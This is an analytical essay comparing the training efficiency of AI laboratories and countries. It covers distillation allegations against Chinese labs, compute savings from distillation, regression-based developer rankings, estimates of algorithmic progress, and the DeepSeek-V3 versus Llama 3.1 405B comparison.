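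The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports that in July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform for large-scale distillation and using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. In September Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts and used the answers for training. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, a Russian report that cites Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

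At the end of September, OpenAI linked Moonshot to a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. It said it couldn't tell whether everyone involved belonged to one group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). The dates limit how much the campaign could have helped K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that the campaign began on 1 July, K3 was released on 16 July, and the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July. Data from the peak came too late for K3 as released, but could help a later model.

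The most direct criticism of DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure came from the NSA, CISA and FBI. In their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek took from American models. They name six companies and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

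This is a fair objection to the figure in principle, but the advisory's evidence doesn't fit the model that the figure covers. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train "R1 and V3". Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several others on the list came out after January 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original V3 or R1. They could have helped with later versions that kept the same names, but DeepSeek never claimed that its figure covered the cost of training those. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the clearest examples of listed models that DeepSeek could have used in time.

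### What the companies and other critics replied

DeepSeek addressed the question of distillation in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published after peer review. The company says V3's pretraining data was ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, and that it didn't intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also says R1's reasoning examples came from its own models. If this is true, DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's work without deliberately distilling it, and so did any other laboratory that trained on the same web pages. The statement about pretraining mentions OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google.

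In July, Moonshot AI denied the charge about K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, credited the improvement to new designs, including a training method that he said makes 20 trillion tokens as useful as 40 trillion. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 for other reasons, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance. Outside researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. China's commerce ministry said that the agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis.

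The accusers have commercial and political interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on China. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, but Anthropic's claims about the number of accounts and exchanges are specific, and it would risk its reputation by inventing them. The records can't show how much better the student models became. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* adds that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which by October covered seven Chinese laboratories, measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector as a whole.

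Courts may not settle the question either. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law has a clear definition of distillation to sue on. Distillation is also not confined to China. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reports that Elon Musk has admitted xAI trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

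Some researchers look for signs of distillation by checking which words and phrases each model uses unusually often. Epoch AI says this evidence could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch is unsure how much weight to give the method, and a model can pick up another's phrases from the web.

### How much compute distillation can save

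Epoch AI's best experimental evidence comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. The table gives their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a set of easier mathematics problems) and GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
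| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek's appendix describes ordinary fine-tuning of these students, with two or three passes over written examples, whereas Epoch AI describes them as having had access to R1's full probabilities. A rival could fine-tune a student on written examples from any model whose reasoning it can read. By the token method, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took about 2×10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for V3's pretraining.

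The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. The smallest model has about 25 times fewer active parameters than R1 and still scores 84% on MATH, but it scores only 34% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by hundreds of times or more on MATH. A laboratory that reported mainly mathematics scores could therefore make its training look much more efficient by distilling a good reasoning model.

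There is less evidence about how much distillation contributes across a broader range of abilities. OLMo 3 did better on several benchmarks than the best open models of its size, with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats a factor of six as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. The bound applies only to OLMo 3, and to tokens rather than all compute. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily take proportionally less compute to train, and the mini models do worse on tests of factual knowledge.

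Epoch AI concludes from this, with little confidence, that a laboratory can get close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, because a model that has to work in many environments probably needs to learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek similarly found that students of its V3.2 specialists scored slightly below their teachers, and that the gap closed only after further reinforcement learning.

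### Whether the teacher's compute should count

A full account of distillation would include the compute for training the student, training the teacher and producing the teacher's outputs. Most counts include only the student's training. DeepSeek's reported post-training compute for R1 does include a teacher, R1-Zero, whose 101,000 GPU-hours are more than two thirds of the total. But the compute it reported for V3 very probably leaves out V3's R1-series teacher.

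When a laboratory trains its own teacher for one student, as DeepSeek did with the specialists for V3.2, the teacher's compute clearly belongs in the student's total. Otherwise the laboratory could move most of its compute into the teacher and report very little for the student. The compute of a teacher that also earns money as a product is harder to assign, since it would appear in the totals of two models.

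When the teacher is a rival's model, the student's developer didn't supply the compute that trained it. Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute, and a follower distils it and reaches the same capability with 20. Adding the leader's 100 units to the follower's total would overstate how much compute the follower used, but leaving them out would make its methods look better than they are, because a laboratory without a strong teacher couldn't repeat the result with 20 units.

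| How to treat the teacher | The follower's compute | Multiplier over the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 20 | 5 |
| Add all of its training | 120 | 0.8 |
| Use what the follower would have needed without it, say 60 | 60 | 1.7 |

The last row is the best measure of the follower's own methods, because it separates the factor of 3 due to distillation from the factor of 1.7 due to everything else. But measuring this requires training the same model again without the teacher's outputs, which outsiders can't do. The first row is still useful to a government that wants to know how much compute a follower needs to catch up, which should count what the follower actually uses, including what it pays for the teacher's outputs.

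The same correction should apply to the leading American laboratories. They distil their own models, and the web pages that DeepSeek described are open to everyone. A comparison that removes distillation only from the Chinese side will underrate the Chinese laboratories.

### A sensitivity test on R1 and o1

Epoch AI's estimates of 4×10^24 FLOP for R1 and 4×10^25 for o1 make R1 look ten times as efficient, assuming that the two models are equally capable. The o1 figure is a guess, and if it could be three times too high or too low, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3.3 to 30. Suppose also that distillation cut DeepSeek's compute by a factor of 3, which is within Epoch AI's "several-fold". Without distillation DeepSeek would have needed 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and the range would fall to about 1.1 to 10.

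| True compute of o1 | o1's compute ÷ R1's | Left after removing distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3×10^25 FLOP | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 4×10^25 FLOP | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1.2×10^26 FLOP | 30 | 10 |

R1's own advantage would then be a factor of about 1 to 10, so DeepSeek's methods could be anywhere from no better than OpenAI's to ten times better. DeepSeek's corrected figures for R1 raise the range to about 1.3 to 12. Adjusting for o1's probable small lead in capability would lower it again.

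This example shows how two uncertain numbers combine, and it doesn't establish that DeepSeek distilled R1 from o1. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used doesn't include o1, and DeepSeek's paper describes a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. If distillation played no part, the advantage would be from 3.3 to 30. Uncertainty about o1 spreads the answer over a factor of nine, and uncertainty about distillation adds a factor of three. A compute figure from OpenAI would therefore narrow the range more than proof of what DeepSeek trained on would.

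## Comparing many models at once by regression

The comparison of R1 with o1 depends mostly on one guess, the compute of o1. A statistical comparison of hundreds of models depends less on any single figure, and errors in individual estimates may partly cancel out. Mertens and colleagues made the most direct attempt to rank developers this way. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of each model's MMLU-Pro score was due to its compute, release date and developer.

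### How the ranking works

The calculation is a linear regression:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 73% has log-odds of about 1. The period effect is the gain that all developers shared by the time a model came out. Mertens and colleagues divided the two and a half years into three periods. The developer effect is how far a company's models score, on average, above or below what their compute and date would predict. The remainder covers everything else about the individual model. They gave each of ten well-known developers its own effect, put the others into three groups by size, and used the small developers as the zero point.

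An effect converts into a compute multiplier in the same way as a gap between two scores:

M = 10^(effect ÷ compute coefficient)

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is 2.3, so a small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek. The same calculation for Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a multiplier of about 60.5. At face value, Microsoft trains 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek, which ranks last of the ten.

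Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which tested open-weight models under the same conditions. Compute is calculated by the token method, as 6 × parameters × tokens. Most of the 809 models are not independent, because 770 of the leaderboard's entries derive from only 211 base models. An entry usually has the same token count as its base model, so a company that fine-tunes well will appear to pretrain efficiently.

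### How uncertain the multipliers are

The paper's regression table gives a standard error for each effect, so we can put a range around each multiplier. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's effect is 0.282 ± 1.96 × 0.224, or −0.157 to 0.721, which converts to a multiplier of about 0.6 to 8. DeepSeek could therefore be less efficient than a small developer or about eight times as efficient.

The next table repeats this for all ten developers, with every value calculated from the published coefficients. The last column uses a separate regression that Mertens and colleagues ran on these developers' 61 most compute-intensive models.

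| Developer | Multiplier over small developers, all models | 95% interval | Multiplier over Meta, all models | Multiplier over Meta, large models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 | 13 | 0.00005 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 | 13 | 9.5 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 57 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 | 2.8 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 | 2.2 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 | 1.8 | 18 |
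| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2.3 to 22 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Google | 6 | 2.0 to 19 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 5 | 1.0 to 23 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 | 0.5 | 7.4 |

The interval for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to 550, a factor of more than 2,000, so the data can't show whether OpenAI trains more efficiently than DeepSeek or a small developer. Microsoft and Nvidia have much narrower intervals and appear to be well ahead of most of the others on this measure.

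These intervals hold the compute coefficient at exactly 0.789, but its standard error is 0.192, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.17. Microsoft's multiplier would be 16 at 1.17 and about 2,600 at 0.41. The true range is probably narrower, because the errors in the coefficient and in the effects are related, but a small change in the coefficient still changes every multiplier substantially.

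The intervals are also too narrow because Mertens and colleagues clustered the standard errors by developer. This is a normal way to allow for similarities among one company's models, but when a company is a single cluster, it leaves out the scatter among those models. That scatter is large. After allowing for developer and date, the model at the 90th percentile turns compute into score 41 times as efficiently as the model at the 10th percentile. This is a gap of about 1.27 in log-odds, roughly the difference between scoring 35% and 65%.

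The 41-fold spread is larger than the 27-fold gap between the first and last of the ten developers. If the remainders follow a bell curve, this scatter alone makes an average of six models uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. On MATH Level 5, a harder set of mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold.

The authors suggest that the scatter comes from experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning choices. Some of it must also come from errors in the compute figures and from test settings, which can move a score by a few points. Whatever the cause, one striking model is weak evidence of how efficient its laboratory is. A company that looks efficient because of V3 or Llama 3.1 405B might look quite different after its next release.

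### Why DeepSeek and Meta change places

DeepSeek is about half as efficient as Meta in the full sample, but more efficient among both the large models and the 61 smaller ones. In the full sample, the difference between the two labs' effects divided by the compute coefficient is (0.282 − 0.535) ÷ 0.789 = −0.32, and 10^−0.32 is 0.48. Among large models, DeepSeek's effect is 2.434, Meta's is 2.028, and the compute coefficient is only 0.467, so DeepSeek is 10^(0.406 ÷ 0.467), or 7.4, times as efficient. Among the smaller models, it is about 1.8 times as efficient.

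This can happen because the two halves have very different compute coefficients, 1.096 for the smaller models and 0.467 for the larger ones. A single coefficient of 0.789 overestimates how much the larger models gained from extra compute. Companies whose models are mostly large then look inefficient, because their scores fall below predictions that were too high.

Another, simpler explanation for DeepSeek's low place is an apparent error in the compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3. In a supplementary table, Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6×10^25. They apparently counted all of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones, which makes V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was. The data include several DeepSeek models, but the paper doesn't give the number. If there were four, correcting V3 alone would double the company's multiplier to about 4.7, level with Meta's.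 DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models may need the same correction.

Nvidia's result is the clearest sign that the large-model regression isn't very reliable. Nvidia ties for first in the full sample. Among large models, its row is blank because the regression measures the other developers against it, and they all come out at least 22,000 times as efficient. No difference in training methods could be that big. Nvidia probably had very few large models in the sample, at least one of which scored badly, and the low compute coefficient then turned a gap in scores into an absurd gap in compute.

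To test their results, Mertens and colleagues tried differently shaped curves for the scores, measured time by quarter and by month, and checked whether the compute coefficient changed between periods. The coefficient did not change to a statistically significant degree, and the company estimates stayed similar. However, all of these tests used the same selection of models and the same compute figures, which are the sources of the problems above.

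### Guessed inputs and missing models

For 16 closed models, Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. These counts give 10^27.6 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 40 times the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If that figure is too high, the paper underestimates OpenAI's multiplier.

The researchers acknowledged the uncertainty and reran everything on the 793 models that don't depend on these guesses. Their main finding was that 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models comes from compute, and they reported that compute remained the dominant cause in the rerun. But without the guessed models, the top scorer is DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is inflated. The score rose by 1.84 in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and V3. Additional compute accounts for about 80% of that rise using the paper's figure for V3,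 but about 25% using V3's active parameters and the same coefficient. The rerun therefore supports the finding less than it seems to. It also can't confirm the multipliers of the closed laboratories, because it removes models on which they depend.

Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. With these models included, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute. The ranking therefore describes conventional models up to early 2025 and doesn't measure how efficiently DeepSeek or OpenAI trains reasoning models.

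A high multiplier also doesn't always mean a better training method. The researchers count good data and teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce". Microsoft's open models of this period were mostly the small Phi models, which learned from synthetic text written by stronger models. Among the models of the ten main developers, Nvidia's Minitron 4B passed a score of 15% with the least compute, 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, and the count leaves out the compute for the larger model. A company that already has a strong model can save compute this way, but a company without one couldn't get the same result from 10^21.4 FLOP alone.

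### Laboratories choose their compute

Another weakness of a regression on published models is that laboratories don't choose their compute at random. They first learn from small experiments how good their methods are, then decide how big the final run should be. Whitfill (2025) worked out this problem mathematically in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

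If laboratories with better methods use less data because they can beat their rivals without it, some models trained on little data will do well because of those methods, and the regression's data coefficient will be too low. Converting an effect into a saving means dividing by that coefficient, so the saving will be too high. If better laboratories use more data instead, the error goes the other way. Whitfill thinks either is plausible.

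Whitfill discusses a 2024 Epoch AI study, which found that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. The study estimated a data coefficient of about 0.04, whereas experiments that kept the method fixed gave about 0.37. The yearly rate, measured in logarithms, could therefore be about nine times too high, which would shrink the threefold yearly saving to about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two coefficients could differ for many other reasons. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the regression gave 16.5% when better methods were paired with more data and 93% when they were paired with less.

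Mertens and colleagues remove part of this problem by giving each major company its own effect, so permanent differences between those companies no longer distort the compute coefficient. But a company that discovers a better method and then changes the size of its next model will still distort it.

### Estimating the effect of compute within one family

Epoch AI used a different method in the study behind its estimate of sixfold yearly savings. The researchers first looked at families of models with the same data and algorithms but different amounts of compute. Within a family, the benefit of compute can't be confused with the benefit of a better method. They used the equation

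capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from a family, then worked out b for every other model and measured how fast it rose over time. The yearly saving in compute is exp(rise in b ÷ k).

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | about 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | about 4 times |
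| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | about 20 times |

For Llama, the saving is exp(0.30 ÷ 0.18), or 5.3 times a year. With the average k of 0.168 it is about sixfold, but the confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50, and each family has only four models. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 gives such a low k, and they trust it less than the others. They also estimated k from all models at once, which attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. The saving then fell to 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models they took as the frontier.

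The same equation can compare two laboratories, although Epoch AI didn't use it for that. V3 scores 8.8 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B on the public ECI, which is about 0.37 on the scale of this study. With k at 0.168, Meta's method would need exp(0.37 ÷ 0.168), or about nine times, as much compute to match V3. Llama used 11.6 times as much compute as V3, so V3's multiplier would be about 9 × 11.6, or roughly 100. The other values of k give multipliers between about 70 and 250. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores or the five months between the releases.

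That is far above the 0.5 and 7.4 from the regressions on many models. Some of the difference is legitimate, because V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are single models, while the regressions average over everything each company released. But much of the rest comes from the miscounted parameters and k. The safest number is still the 11.6 in compute itself.

### The dispute over catch-up progress

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves across the field vary widely. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives one of the highest. For each level of capability, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. On a weighted average of the lines, the compute needed to reach a given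 level fell by a factor of about 60 a year. On the median line, it fell by a factor of 16.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Epoch AI study, objected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result. He said these models were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next developer to reach the same level would appear to have made enormous progress when it had only avoided the waste. In his view, catching up with Llama or Grok is different from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and a single average doesn't describe either.

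Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the two models didn't explain the whole result, though he thought this was a large drop from removing only two. He also agreed that three times a year is too low for this kind of progress.

The Grok example still shows how the method can count a difference between two laboratories as progress over time. At one level of capability, Scher's line starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, and the line implies a 30,000-fold reduction in compute per year. Even without Grok 3, it implies a reduction of more than 3,000-fold. Epoch AI gives a similar case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and a fifth of the compute, which a careless calculation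 would annualize to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues ranks xAI first among large models, the opposite of the common belief that Shah described. Shah may have had different xAI models in mind, and the estimate for xAI is extremely uncertain, so the disagreement probably means little.

"Catch-up" progress also differs from progress at the frontier. A follower can learn from the leader's outputs and knows that the goal is achievable, so its saving may be much larger than the improvement in the best laboratories' methods. That makes the higher rates more suitable for judging a follower such as DeepSeek than for judging OpenAI. The choice matters even for V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months apart:

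| Assumed saving per year | Ordinary progress in five months | Part of V3's 11.6-fold advantage left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 times | 7.3 times |
| 10 times | 2.6 times | 4.4 times |
| 16 times | 3.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 60 times | 5.5 times | 2.1 times |

At the highest rate, most of DeepSeek's apparent advantage over Meta is what any competent developer would have gained by starting later. Anson Ho, who led the Epoch AI study, reviewed estimates of the rate in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and guessed about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Ho acknowledged that one of his earlier papers had wrongly assumed equally good software at every laboratory. A ranking of laboratories has to drop that assumption. Policy researchers still quote the whole range of estimates, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times.

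### Whether one multiplier is enough

All these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give good reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with a Transformer and with an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

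They describe the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). Loss above its floor falls as a power of compute, and when both algorithms have the same exponent, f(C) is a constant. When the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − old exponent ÷ new exponent)

If the exponents are 0.06 and 0.09, the gain is proportional to the cube root of the compute, so a run with 1,000 times the compute has ten times the gain.

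The Transformer's advantage did grow like this.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Easier loss target | 7.9 times |
| Harder loss target | 29 times |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Compute typical of 2023, extrapolated | 352 times |

The last figure applies to Transformers trained with the balance of parameters and data that developers used before 2022. Correcting that balance improved efficiency by another factor of 3.7 at the same scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

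The other changes they tested gave small savings, mostly less than a factor of two, that didn't depend on scale. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a saving of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the combined model saved only 7.9 times. Multiplying the savings that a laboratory claims for each feature of its design will therefore probably overestimate the whole model's efficiency.

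The result also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. These models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so by that measure the growth is zero.

The largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and V3 uses more than 1,000 times as many for each token. Epoch AI criticised the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, and they accept that a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better. Ho thinks better data explains a large part of recent progress, because capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

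Nobody has shown that the methods of DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI differ in this way. All three use Transformers, and the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested left the exponent nearly unchanged. If today's laboratories differ only in such details, one multiplier might describe them fairly well. But they also differ in data, number of experts and reinforcement learning, any of which could change how a model benefits from scale.

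Epoch AI's estimates of k, 0.15 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and 0.12 for Meta's Llama 3.1, give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If those figures were exact, and the two companies' methods were equally efficient at some amount of compute, Alibaba's would be 1.8 times as efficient as Meta's at ten times that amount and 3.2 times as efficient at a hundred times. But the estimates for Meta's model families range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the gap between the two companies could easily be noise. Measuring it properly would take a series of models of different sizes from each laboratory, all trained with the same recipe, and most publish only one or two.

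## Moving from laboratories to countries

Most laboratories publish the training compute of only one or two models, so claims about whole countries are usually based on comparing a few well-known pairs of models. The best pair is DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, because both companies published enough to calculate the compute and anyone can download and test both models.

### The best-documented pair

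Llama's training run used 3.8×10^25 FLOP and V3's used 3.3×10^24, a raw ratio of 11.6. Meta's published figure matches the token method, which gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.79×10^25. Meta used 5% more tokens than DeepSeek, so nearly all of the ratio comes from the difference in active parameters.

How evenly matched the two models are depends on the test. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek tested both base models, before any post-training, with the same settings. Llama was slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a public collection, scoring 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548, where lower is better. The score is per byte, so the models' different tokenizers didn't matter. V3 was far ahead on MMLU-Pro and better at mathematics and code, while Llama was better at reading comprehension.

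The finished chat models were closer on MMLU-Pro. But DeepSeek's scores for Llama's chat model on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA match Meta's own published scores to the decimal place. DeepSeek may have copied them, in which case the two models weren't tested under the same conditions.

The table converts each gap into DeepSeek's compute multiplier over Meta. The MMLU-Pro conversion comes from Mertens and colleagues. The loss conversion assumes that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above a floor of 0.3 to 0.4 bits per byte, which is a guess. The last column corrects for the five months between the releases. At sixfold progress a year, those months account for a factor of 6^(5/12), or 2.1.

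| How the models are matched | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Multiplier | After the date correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as equally good | | | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Loss of the base models (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 7.6 to 9 | 3.6 to 4.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, base models | 64.4% | 52.8% | 47 | 22 |
| MMLU-Pro, chat models | 75.9% | 73.3% | 17 | 8 |

DeepSeek is ahead in every row of the table. Even if methods improved 60-fold a year, the highest rate anyone has seriously proposed, the smallest multiplier would still be about 1.4. We can therefore be fairly confident that DeepSeek trained V3 more efficiently than Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, but we are much less certain by how much.

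### Why one pair can't stand for two countries

Meta could have used less compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, over a mixture of experts to "maximize training stability". Meta chose simple post-training methods for a similar reason. Most of the 11.6-fold ratio therefore reflects one company's decision to use more compute to lower the risk of a failed training run. Other American companies had chosen differently. DeepSeek describes its design as a finer-grained version of earlier ones such as Google's GShard, and most outsiders believe that OpenAI's GPT-4 was also a mixture of experts.

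The size of the run also affects the result. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP and scored 66.4% on MMLU-Pro. The 405-billion-parameter model used six times as much compute, which by the same conversion should have raised the score to about 78%, but it scored 73.3%. Before the date correction, DeepSeek's multiplier over Meta is about 17 against the large Llama and 7.5 against the small one. Meta also used the large model to improve the small one during post-training, and the small model's compute total leaves this out.

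Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek was on the same cost curve as the rest of the industry. He wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, but not by nearly as much as people had suggested. Judging by his remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model took 3.6 to 9.4 times as much compute as V3. Ordinary progress in the six months between the release of Sonnet and that of V3 would explain a factor of 2.4, leaving a factor of 1.5 to 3.8 attributable to DeepSeek.

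Release dates may be the wrong ones to use, though. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he was writing. That was eight to eleven months before V3 came out. Ordinary progress would then explain a factor of 3.3 to 5.2, and DeepSeek's remaining multiplier would be between 0.7 and 2.8. Sonnet also scored higher than V3 on some of the harder tests DeepSeek ran, such as GPQA (65.0% against 59.1%), and adjusting for that would lower the multiplier further.

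Amodei's argument therefore works reasonably well for Anthropic's model, if one trusts his cost figure, but not for Meta's. At his own rate of fourfold a year, five months of progress account for only a factor of 1.8 in the 11.6-fold gap, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. A simple way to reconcile the two results is that, at the end of 2024, DeepSeek was roughly as efficient as the leading American laboratories and Meta was less efficient than they were.

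Chinese laboratories also differ from one another. DeepSeek tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in the same way as V3. Qwen uses 72 billion parameters for each token, so training it took more compute than training V3 unless Alibaba used fewer than 7.6 trillion tokens. Qwen still did worse, with a loss of 0.638 and a score of 58.3% on MMLU-Pro. If Alibaba had been the only Chinese company to publish, the comparison with Meta would have been unclear, because Qwen beat Llama on MMLU-Pro with less than a fifth of the active parameters but had a much higher loss.

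A country's efficiency could mean the efficiency of its best laboratory, the average across its laboratories, or an average weighted by each laboratory's chip count. Suppose the United States has three laboratories with efficiencies of 6, 4 and 1, and China has three with 5, 2 and 1. The United States is ahead on both the best laboratory and the simple average. But if only the American laboratory at 1 and the Chinese laboratory at 5 publish, readers will conclude that China is five times as efficient.

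The real situation is similar, since the strongest American companies publish no compute figures for individual models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that Americans keep believing in a hidden Chinese advantage, although Chinese models have consistently lagged in evaluations, partly because they mistake individual examples for the whole field.

### Whether scarcity makes laboratories efficient

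The argument for a Chinese advantage starts with incentives. Chinese laboratories have less money than American ones, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion on it in 2025. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes the leading American laboratories as betting that superior hardware will produce transformative abilities.

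Under these conditions, a laboratory with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. A laboratory whose runs are many times larger loses more when an idea fails, so it may keep to recipes it knows will work. Epoch AI described this argument but rejected most of it, though Meta's reason for choosing a dense model fits it well.

Chinese laboratories' published designs are the best evidence for this view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names mixture-of-experts models and efficient attention as the main results of the effort to get more from limited compute and memory. In V3, DeepSeek also improved how a mixture-of-experts model distributes its work. The model sends each token to the few blocks, or experts, that score highest for it. If most tokens go to the same experts, the chips that hold the others are mostly idle. The usual remedy, adding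 a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, makes the model slightly worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the method lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises the bonus of idle ones. DeepSeek compared the two methods at two model sizes, with the same data each time, and the new method did better on most tests. At the larger size, it raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 74.5%.

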